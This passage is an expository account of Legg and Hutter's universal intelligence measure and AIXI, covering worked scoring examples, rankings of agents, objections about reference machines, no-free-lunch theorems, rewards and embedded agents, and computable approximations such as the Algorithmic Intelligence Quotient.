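An agent can use Occam's razor correctly and still do badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a yes and nothing for a no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but a yes to the thirteenth gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter's measure includes this environment, but its program presumably needs extra bits to describe the exception, so it has less weight than the ordinary game in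 which a yes always wins the note. On average, intelligent players do better.

An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight, which is also the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. To keep the total weight finite, no program for the reference machine can be the beginning of another. Without this restriction, there could be 2ⁿ programs of n bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every length would add 1 to the total. With it, the weights add up to at most 1, though they still depend on the choice of reference machine.

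The finished formula multiplies the agent's value in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

E is the class of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. Legg and Hutter call Υ (capital upsilon) the agent's *universal intelligence*. It is the Legg-Hutter score and lies between 0 and 1.

### A toy case

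Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The table gives the values that three invented agents achieve in them.

| Agent | Complexity 1 (weight 1/2) | Complexity 2 (weight 1/4) | Complexity 3 (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Beginner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

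The generalist scores three and a half times as much as the specialist, as one would expect from a definition that stresses a wide range of environments. But the beginner outscores both, although it earns nothing in two of the three environments. An agent that was perfect in both of the more complex environments but earned nothing in the simplest would score only 0.375. To overtake the beginner, the generalist would have to raise its value from 0.5 to more than 0.571 in every environment.

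So an agent's score depends on which environments it does well in, not only on how many. A reader of the verbal definition would probably call the generalist the most intelligent of the three, but under the formula, failing in one simple environment can lower an agent's score more than failing in many complex ones. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's carries 1,024 times the weight. Although this weighting favours simple environments, the full sum contains infinitely many environments, and an agent that did well only in the simplest would miss whatever the rest contribute.

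Nobody can make such a table for real environments, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. A programmer who writes a 500-bit program for an environment learns only that the environment's weight is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

Legg and Hutter accept this and defend it by comparison with randomness. In mathematics, an infinite sequence of digits counts as random if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a limited number of tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a sequence that followed a regular pattern and still passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define a concept in its strongest form and then look for better tests of it, and they leave constructing a practical test to later work. Such a definition can still be useful for comparing agents if there are ways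 to argue that one ranks above another without computing their scores.

### Ranking agents without computing their scores

Legg and Hutter begin with an agent that chooses its actions at random. It collects some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it never exploits a pattern. Only an agent trying to fail would be likely to score lower.

Deep Blue also gets a very low score. Its value in chess is very high, but chess adds little to the sum. Legg and Hutter don't estimate the complexity of chess, but if the shortest program for it, including the opponent, were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a perfect result could add no more than that. In Fievet's article, they say that Deep Blue's low score agrees with their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

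In his thesis, Legg compares Deep Blue with an agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…. This agent gets the higher score, because those sequences have very short programs and Deep Blue can't learn to predict them. Legg admits that Deep Blue should intuitively rank higher, but argues that such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess machines, since any human who can play chess can easily learn to predict a row of zeros. That is a fair description of people, but he intended the measure for machines, so the result is still odd. He also wrote in 2008 that AI had gone backwards by this measure, because early researchers had worked on simple but general reasoning and pattern matching, and later ones on narrow systems.

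Legg and Hutter don't say whether Deep Blue would outscore the random agent, and their description doesn't determine the answer. In their framework, an agent has a response to every possible history, including histories unrelated to chess. Deep Blue has no definite score until someone specifies how it responds to inputs such as a weather report.

Legg and Hutter place a simple learning agent above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best rewards so far, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments contain a pattern this agent can exploit.

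The simple learner does badly, however, in an environment that offers two actions, up and down, and gives a reward only when the agent switches between them. The best policy is to alternate, but an agent that doesn't remember its last action can't learn this. Legg and Hutter therefore rank an agent that keeps statistics on the last two rounds above the simple learner.

This agent still can't plan, because it considers only the next reward. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, for no reward. In the round after a climb, it slides down whatever it does and receives 2^(−k). The agent that can't plan will rest, apart from an occasional random climb. Resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while alternately climbing and sliding from the first round gives 1/3. An agent that adds up its estimates for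 the next two rewards finds the better policy, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher still.

They argue for this order on the grounds that each new agent can exploit every regularity its predecessor could, and some others. This is plausible but not a proof. A table covering two rounds has more entries than a table covering one, so it takes longer to fill, and in environments whose rewards shrink quickly, slow learning lowers the total reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that with more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which one scores higher.

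Legg and Hutter can't place people in the ranking. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs, and most computable environments look nothing like the ones in which people evolved. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, but say this is difficult to know without experiments.

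### AIXI

AIXI is at the top of the ranking. Legg explains how it works by starting with an agent that knows its environment in advance. This agent can search through every possible future, calculate the expected reward of each course of action, and take the best one. It does as well as any agent can in its own environment, but it isn't general, and Legg calls the prior knowledge "in some sense cheating".

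AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all of them at once. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s found an ideal method for predicting sequences whose rule is unknown. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the method to agents whose actions affect what happens next. Write x for an observation and reward together, and ν for a possible environment. AIXI predicts with the *mixture* ξ:

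$$\xi(x_1\ldots x_t\mid a_1\ldots a_{t-1})=\sum_{\nu\in E}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_1\ldots x_t\mid a_1\ldots a_{t-1})$$

Each environment contributes the probability it gives to the history, multiplied by its weight in the Legg-Hutter score. Environments that predicted the history better therefore gain influence relative to the others. This is ordinary *Bayesian* reasoning, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it in proportion to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

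In the toy case, the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 become about 57%, 29% and 14% when scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose AIXI presses a button and a light comes on. The probability of this was 0.1 in the simplest environment, 0.5 in the middle one and 0.8 in the most complex. Multiplying each original weight by the matching probability gives 0.05, 0.125 and 0.1, or about 18%, 45% and 36% after scaling. The middle environment is now the most likely, although the simplest began with twice its weight.

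AIXI then chooses its action by looking ahead. If h is the history so far, and AIXI plans up to round m, the rule is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+2}}\cdots\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{x_m}(r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(x_{t+1}\ldots x_m\mid h,\,a_t\ldots a_{m-1})$$

AIXI looks ahead much as a chess program searches through its own moves and its opponent's replies. At each "max" it takes its best action, and at each sum it averages over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probability under the mixture. The full definition lets m grow without limit.

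Because AIXI takes account of what it would learn, it explores when exploring increases its expected total reward. For example, it might have to choose each round between a safe lever that always gives a reward of 0.3 and an uncertain lever that is equally likely to give 0.5 every round or nothing ever. With one round left, AIXI pulls the safe lever, because the uncertain one has an expected reward of 0.25. With two rounds left, pulling the safe lever twice would give 0.6. Trying the uncertain lever first gives 0.25 on average and shows AIXI which lever is better, so it can expect 0.4 from the second round, the average of 0.5 and 0.3. The total is 0.65, so AIXI tries the uncertain lever first.

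No computer could run AIXI. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each round, looking ten rounds ahead would mean checking 10²⁰ futures, and AIXI looks ahead without limit. It also needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can compute.

### Why AIXI comes out on top

An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its value in each environment, weighted by simplicity and added up. The mixture ξ blends the same environments with the same weights. The agent's score is therefore equal to its value in the mixture:

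$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)=V(\pi,\xi)$$

AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward in the mixture, so no agent can have a higher score. Hutter originally defined AIXI with discounted rewards, so Legg adjusts the definition by dropping the discounting and limiting AIXI to environments with a total reward of at most 1. He then calls AIXI the most intelligent agent "by construction".

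AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that it is intelligent in any ordinary sense. Anyone who thinks the measure's weights are wrong would object to AIXI for the same reason. Theorems about how AIXI performs in particular environments are better evidence.

Hutter proved, for example, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak result, since many agents may have this property. A stronger result concerns agents that eventually learn to do as well as if they had known their environment from the start. If some agent can do this throughout a given class of environments, so can a version of AIXI designed for that class. Legg's thesis identifies several classes where this is possible, including classification problems, repeated games, and rows of slot machines with unknown odds.

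AIXI can still fail badly. Legg describes an environment, taken from Hutter, with two unmarked doors. One leads to a heaven of plentiful reward and the other to a hell with none, and the agent cannot come back from either. AIXI and every other general agent can only guess which door to take, because there is another environment in which the doors are swapped. No agent can be perfect in both, so the highest possible score is lower than the total of the weights.

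Learning can also be slow. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, 10 bits are enough to specify it, but an agent that tries the buttons one at a time will press about 500 wrong ones on average before finding it. Each extra bit doubles the number of buttons to search. Legg describes the theory's lack of general results about how fast AIXI learns as a significant weakness.

### The upper limit in Legg's thesis

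Legg writes that AIXI's score "upper bounds the intelligence of all future machines", however powerful their hardware and algorithms. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still used universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum that includes AGI and ASI.

Ordinary machines could in principle come very close to this limit. The total reward in every environment is bounded, so rewards after enough rounds add almost nothing to an agent's score. A finite table listing AIXI's action for every possible history up to that point would score nearly as much as AIXI. But the table would be enormous, and no general procedure could compute its entries.

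In his thesis, Legg used AIXI as an ideal to measure real algorithms against, and asked how much of its power a computable agent could have. Solomonoff's method, which is incomputable, can learn to predict any computable sequence, but no computer program can. Given any program that predicts 0s and 1s, a programmer can write another that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so that the predictor is always wrong. Generating that sequence may take a program about as long as the predictor itself, so the sequence may have little effect on a large predictor's score. But Legg also found that an algorithm able to predict every sequence up to some moderate complexity would have to be very complex itself. Beyond a certain complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such algorithms. He concluded that researchers should aim to predict sequences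 that a computer can generate with limited time and memory.

Legg also considered using the measure to guide artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many programs, keeps the best and varies them. Natural evolution favours whatever spreads genes, but researchers could select for intelligence directly. They would start with trivial pattern problems and gradually add harder ones, while checking that the programs could still solve the easy ones. Legg said nobody knew how well this would work.

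The upper limit does not show how far below it people are. Legg compared the brain with computer hardware to argue that machines could surpass people. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much power. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and by his figures the wires on a microchip carry them 4 million times faster. He concluded that if the brain is a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent one possible. He then quoted Good's definition and his argument for an intelligence explosion.

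In his thesis, Legg uses "super intelligent" both for AIXI, which has the highest possible score, and for a future machine that is more intelligent than people. He did not say what score a machine would need to qualify in the second sense. He could hardly have based one on human performance, since nobody knew what a person would score.

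## Objections to the measure and the replies

When Legg and Hutter presented their formula at conferences, the most common criticism was that no equation could define intelligence. Nobody who took this view would explain it when asked. Others said the formula was obviously right and already well known, because it only adds Occam's razor to reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter replied that nobody had combined the pieces in this way before, and that they also had to argue that the result deserves to be called intelligence. Later critics have raised more specific objections and have proved some of them mathematically.

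### The choice of reference machine

Switching to another reference machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter say that this gives the measure some protection against the choice of machine. But each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a change of 100 bits alters the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how to design a universal computer that gives most of the weight to any chosen environment, such as a chess match. On this computer, the one-digit program "1" produces the chess match, and every other working program has to begin with a long row of 0s. The computer is still universal because it can run any program after the 0s. With eleven 0s, the chess match has a weight of 1/2, and all other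 environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. If Deep Blue always wins the match, it scores about 0.5 on this computer. The simple learning agent that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue scores almost nothing.

AIXI's score depends just as much on the choice of reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the environment with two doors, in which heaven gives the maximum reward forever and hell gives none. Suppose that AIXI, built for one reference machine, begins by going left. A second machine can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where left leads to hell and right leads to heaven. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that always goes right scores at least 0.999. A third machine could swap the doors and reverse the scores.

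Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. For any version of AIXI, there are reference machines under which it scores arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score close to 1. There are also reference machines under which any given computable policy, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

The second result relies on a *dogmatic prior*, which is built around a chosen policy. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this penalty, because environments with and without it look the same to that agent. If the environment with the penalty has about 99% of the weight, deviating can earn at most about 1% of the maximum reward,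 so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects to earn more than that by doing so. For example, if the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing.

A bad reference machine makes a predictor commit only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees what happens whether or not its guess was right. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if the reference machine makes it too cautious to explore, it may never discover its error.

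The same paper also addresses Hutter's proof that no agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, so the result gives no reason to prefer AIXI. If a rival does better than a given policy in one environment, another environment behaves identically until the two policies first choose different actions, then gives the rival the minimum reward from then on and the original policy the maximum.

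Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine can change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and suggested limiting its complexity. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal computers simulate one another. He treated the ease of each simulation as a probability of moving from one computer to another. He then looked for a distribution over computers that these moves would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

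Another proposal is to admit only machines that can simulate a chosen standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter point out that somebody still has to choose the standard. The rule also may not exclude dogmatic machines. With the 1% threshold above, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The original machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a fairly short program if the favoured policy is as simple as "do nothing".

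A more optimistic response treats the dependence on the machine as useful. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence reflects the many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs.

The objection that scores depend on the choice of reference machine refutes the claim that the formula gives a single objective scale. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that the measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria, but in 2015 Hutter co-wrote a paper calling it "entirely subjective". Researchers can agree on a reference machine before they compare agents, but until they do, calling an agent the most intelligent possible is meaningless.

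### No free lunch

Under the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. Bruce Edmonds and others argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible.

A small prediction game shows why the theorem holds. A player guesses the digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s, one at a time, sees each digit after guessing it, and earns a point for each correct guess. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, then at every turn the next digit is 0 in half of the strings that are still possible and 1 in the other half. A player who has seen 11, for example, is as likely to be right by guessing 0 as by guessing 1. Every strategy therefore averages 1.5 points.

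Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. But which agent scores higher then depends on the weights. Suppose the string 111 has half the weight in the game and the other seven strings share the rest equally. Always guessing 1 then averages about 2.14 points, and always guessing 0 averages about 0.86. Giving half the weight to 000 instead would reverse the result.

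Hibbard proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for agents. He considered environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to a state they have left, and he gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, there is another that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the two apart beforehand, and because the state never recurs, it can't use what it learns there later.

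Hibbard gives reasons to think these conditions hold in the real universe. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite machine, and argues from the second law of thermodynamics that it never exactly repeats a state. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future. Favouring short programs does this, because they tend to produce regular behaviour.

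Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simpler environments by Occam's razor. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject this justification, saying they are "not aware of a serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. Simplicity is vague, and people interpret it in very different ways. Scientists also find simple and complex things side by side, such as elementary particles and galaxies. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can matter for practical reasons, and they quote a recent argument by Tom Sterkenburg that justifies Occam's razor in machine learning without assuming that the best hypothesis is simple. That argument is about which learning methods work well, so it can't show that the world itself is probably simple.

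Manski has long criticised researchers who draw strong conclusions from assumptions they can't support. He and Dominitz would rather a decision-maker list the possible states of the world, then first rule out any action if another does at least as well in all of them and better in some. They say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, so a measure built on this approach might leave many agents unranked.

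The complaint about vagueness is the weaker part of their case. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly once someone has chosen a reference machine, though people could disagree about which machine to choose. Very complex environments must also get little weight, because the weights have to add up to a finite total and only finitely many environments have programs below any given length. But this doesn't require the weights to halve with every extra bit of program length, or establish that any particular simple environment should outweigh any particular complex one.

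Legg and Hutter also defend the weights without assuming that the world is simple. Intelligence tests already count the simplest continuation of a pattern as the right answer. On this view, giving simpler environments more weight reflects what people mean by intelligent behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of calling the measure "intelligence", but it doesn't show that an agent with a high score would succeed in the actual world.

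Hibbard objected to the weights for a different reason. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, he argued, but the environments in the formula are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so one might want to give them more weight. He kept this point in the shorter version he published in 2009, noting that his reviewers had discouraged it. Legg and Hutter would answer that the agent has to guess which environment it is in, so each environment is also a possible answer.

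The theorem therefore doesn't refute the measure, but it shows how much the measure depends on its weights. Occam's razor supports those weights better as an account of what people call intelligent than as a claim about the world.

### Environments of no interest to people

Most computable environments are unrelated to anything people want done. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth will do better on Earth than AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving for the first time, even though Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

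Genewein and colleagues reply that anyone who finds the class too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". They distinguish a hard restriction, which removes all other tasks, from a soft one, which gives them less weight.

A hard restriction invalidates many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. In the toy case with three environments, the specialist did well only in the most complex one and had the lowest score, but it would come first if only that environment counted. AIXI could likewise lose to an agent designed for the tasks on the list. A new version of AIXI could consider only the listed tasks, but it might not learn to predict its real environment if that environment isn't on the list. Genewein and colleagues warn that restricting the class of environments requires strong extra assumptions, at least implicitly.

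Restricting the measure to tasks that interest people would also make it relative to humans. One reason Legg and Hutter gave for their approach was that it avoids defining intelligence by the standards of a particular culture or species. And nobody can yet list the tasks that will interest people in the future.

Changing the reference machine is one way to make a soft restriction. Hibbard suggested describing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. People describe the physical world largely in numbers, so environments that resemble it would have shorter programs and more weight. He also suggested a minimum program length, so that a few tiny environments couldn't dominate the score. This approach uses the measure's dependence on the reference machine to make it more relevant, but it also lets whoever designs the language decide which environments matter.

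Genewein and colleagues say that they use the score to think about what happens as the range of tasks grows, rather than literally. A large neural network may beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but if both have had the same training data, AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the range widens. The broad class is useful for this kind of reasoning. But the objection is right when the aim is to judge whether a particular machine has surpassed people at work they care about, and the class then has to be restricted in some way.

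Other critics think the class of computable environments is too narrow, because the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time. Even if physicists discovered an incomputable process, computable approximations would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably still do well in the real one.

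### Goals as rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent its rewards. Critics objected that this suits chess but not the universe, where no reward is defined for a particular agent. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter agree that reward might seem to belong to the agent. But if the agent controlled its own rewards, they reply, the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment to keep the definition simple.

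This explains where rewards come from, but it doesn't show that a single number per round can express every goal. Legg and Hutter don't try to prove that it can.

They also allow only rewards between 0 and 1, so no environment can punish an agent. Alexander and Hutter extend the range down to −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which action is best unless the agent can leave. A player should stay at a free slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should walk away if it always pays between −1 and 0.

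Allowing punishments means an agent's score can be negative. For every agent, Alexander and Hutter define a *dual* that behaves as the original would if it mistook every reward for a punishment and vice versa. The dual therefore uses the original's skill at gaining rewards to collect punishments. They argue that the dual's score should be the negative of the original's, and prove that this holds if the reference machine treats rewards and punishments alike.

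Alexander and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program begins with a label, POS or NEG, that determines whether the signs of the rewards are reversed. Every environment then has a mirror image with a program of the same length and therefore the same weight. If an agent that always presses the left button collects 0.6 in one environment, it loses 0.6 in the mirror image, and the two cancel. Any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards therefore scores exactly 0. On the original scale from 0 to 1, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes 1/2 as the natural score for an agent that acts at random. A similarly symmetric choice of weights produces that score.

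An agent with a score of −0.9 may not be stupid, since getting every question wrong on a long true-or-false test is as hard as getting every question right. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign, which would give credit to an agent that skilfully pursues punishment. They do not choose between the signed score, which measures performance, and the unsigned score, which measures the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

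Neither version can measure the ability of an agent that is indifferent to rewards. Suppose a machine could outwit everyone alive but pursued its own aim regardless of reward. With a symmetric reference machine, it would score 0. It would still be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which depends on what a machine can do. The Legg-Hutter score measures how well an agent pursues the goals its environment sets, so a low score isn't evidence that a machine can't do other things.

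### Time and the giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine seems to have no intelligence of its own, even though it behaves intelligently. Legg and Hutter accept that this objection applies to any measure based only on behaviour, including theirs.

Leike and Hutter prove that a long enough lookup table can come arbitrarily close to any agent's score on Legg's measure, not only AIXI's.

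The table would be too big to build. Suppose each reward counts 5% less than the one before, and the environment has ten possible responses in each round. To come within 0.01 of AIXI's score in every case, the table has to cover 90 rounds, which requires about 10⁸⁹ entries. That is close to the limit of 10⁹⁰ bits that Hibbard cites for the universe.

Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table, because either could solve a huge range of problems. Their reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument is similar. Searle imagined a person who follows written rules for replying in Chinese without understanding a word of it, and concluded that a machine could likewise appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding improves performance in some environment, their score includes its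 effect, and if it never does, it has no practical importance. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will the same way.

This is a consistent position for people who aim to build capable machines, and it resolves the philosophical puzzle about the table. But it leaves a practical problem, because in their framework the environment waits as long as the agent takes to act. An agent that needs a million years to choose a chess move scores the same as one that makes the same move in a second, even though the slower agent would lose a timed game.

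When Legg and Hutter discuss turning the definition into a test, they suggest measuring an environment's complexity by the running time of the program that describes it, as well as by the program's length. This would give slow environments less weight but would not penalise slow agents. Penalising slow agents would require limiting the time or computing power they may use, as efficiency-based definitions of intelligence do. The objection therefore holds for any machine that has to act in the real world.

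### AIXI outside its own world

AIXI considers every computable environment and no others. Because AIXI itself is not computable, it does not consider environments that contain it or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an AIXI agent loses its guarantee of accurate prediction when it meets another AIXI agent. A Bayesian agent is sure to end up with accurate predictions if it gave the true environment some weight from the beginning, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Neither AIXI agent has given any weight to an environment that contains the other, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

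The list has to be rich enough from the outset to include the agents that use it. Adding the missing agent later doesn't solve the problem, because when the first player adds the second player's strategy to the possibilities it considers, its best strategy may change. The second player then has to add this new strategy, which may change the second player's best strategy in turn, and so on.

Theorists had already found one way to construct such a list. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer such questions about programs that consult it, so those programs need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues showed that there can be a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the probable output of programs that consult it. This is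 possible partly because the oracle can assign outputs to programs that never finish. AIXI-like agents with access to a reflective oracle can include one another among the possibilities they consider.

Those agents still treat themselves as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, replace the environment with a *universe* that contains both the agent and everything around it. An *embedded* agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learning about itself can change its beliefs about other agents.

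The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows the difference. Two identical copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can see the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its twin's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the twin does. Its twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it cooperates, and both get 3.

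Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational here, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with those who say an agent should choose the action it would be best to learn it had taken. They also show that a preference for short programs encourages this reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can describe both.

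To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues introduce a *reflective universal inductor*, an ideal predictor that considers universes whose programs can query the predictor itself. Its definition is circular, so they had to prove that at least one self-consistent version exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign made-up outputs to programs that never finish. But all agents that use it must start with the same weights, and they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents that use reflective oracles have neither restriction, though no computer could run either kind of agent. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two to future work.

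The extension therefore answers the objection for ideal agents. The original problem was less serious when scoring ordinary machines, because they are computable and the class already includes environments full of them. But the Legg-Hutter score does treat agents as separate from their environments. It compares different agents in the same environment, so an opponent in that environment stays the same when the agent changes. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent, defecting always earns more, even if the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, so the score never rewards an agent for cooperating with its copy.

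## Attempts to compute the measure and test agents with it

Legg and Hutter wrote that a definition of intelligence should ideally lead to an effective test. Theirs can't be used as a test directly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and the formula requires infinitely many environments that each last forever. Since 2010, researchers have built tests that keep as much of the definition as a computer can handle.

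In *Measuring universal intelligence*, the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explained why a test based on Legg's measure needs more than a random sample of environments, a fixed number of rounds in each, and a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They estimated that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry roughly 95% of the weight, so trivial problems would decide the result. Many other environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

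### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an *anytime* test, which the examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score. It uses only environments in which the agent never loses the ability to affect its rewards, which rules out the environment with the doors to heaven and hell. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random has an expected reward of 0. The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, so doubling that time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of program length.

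The test begins with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for each. The time limit then grows by half with every new environment. The complexity ξ rises or falls with the agent's average reward R in the environment it has just left:

$$\xi_{\text{new}}=\xi\left(1+\frac{R}{2}\right)$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.6 at complexity 10 moves up to complexity 13, and one that averages −0.6 drops to complexity 7. The final score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

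Some of the rules exist to stop cheating. An agent could make random moves very fast until it got lucky, then stop and keep its good average. The test therefore ignores a larger share of an agent's moves the longer the agent sits idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first tenth of the time and then stops, only the first move counts.

The time limits make speed part of the score, which answers the objection that Legg and Hutter's formula ignores it, but they give speed a great deal of influence. A person who needs a second per move can't act at all in the first 35 environments, which pass in about three seconds. After 21 minutes the test has used 50 environments, so even perfect play in the other 15 gives a score of only 0.3. After a whole day the highest possible score is still about 0.42. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts moves instead of seconds, and suggest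 using both to find out whether an agent is slow or unintelligent. They describe the results they would expect from different kinds of agent but don't test any.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a way to avoid calculating complexity. They generate each environment by choosing the bits of a program at random until the program ends, so short programs get their extra weight automatically. The agent's *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ) is its plain average over N sampled programs:

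$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V(\pi,p_i)$$

Here V̂ is the reward the agent collects in one trial with program pᵢ. This saves a lot of computation. In an earlier test, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removed about a tenth of the programs. Rewards ran from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards changed sign, as in Alexander and Hutter's later proof, so an agent acting at random scored 0.

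In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random chooses every action by chance.
2. Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) is a basic form of *Q-learning*, which keeps a table estimating the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well.
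6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

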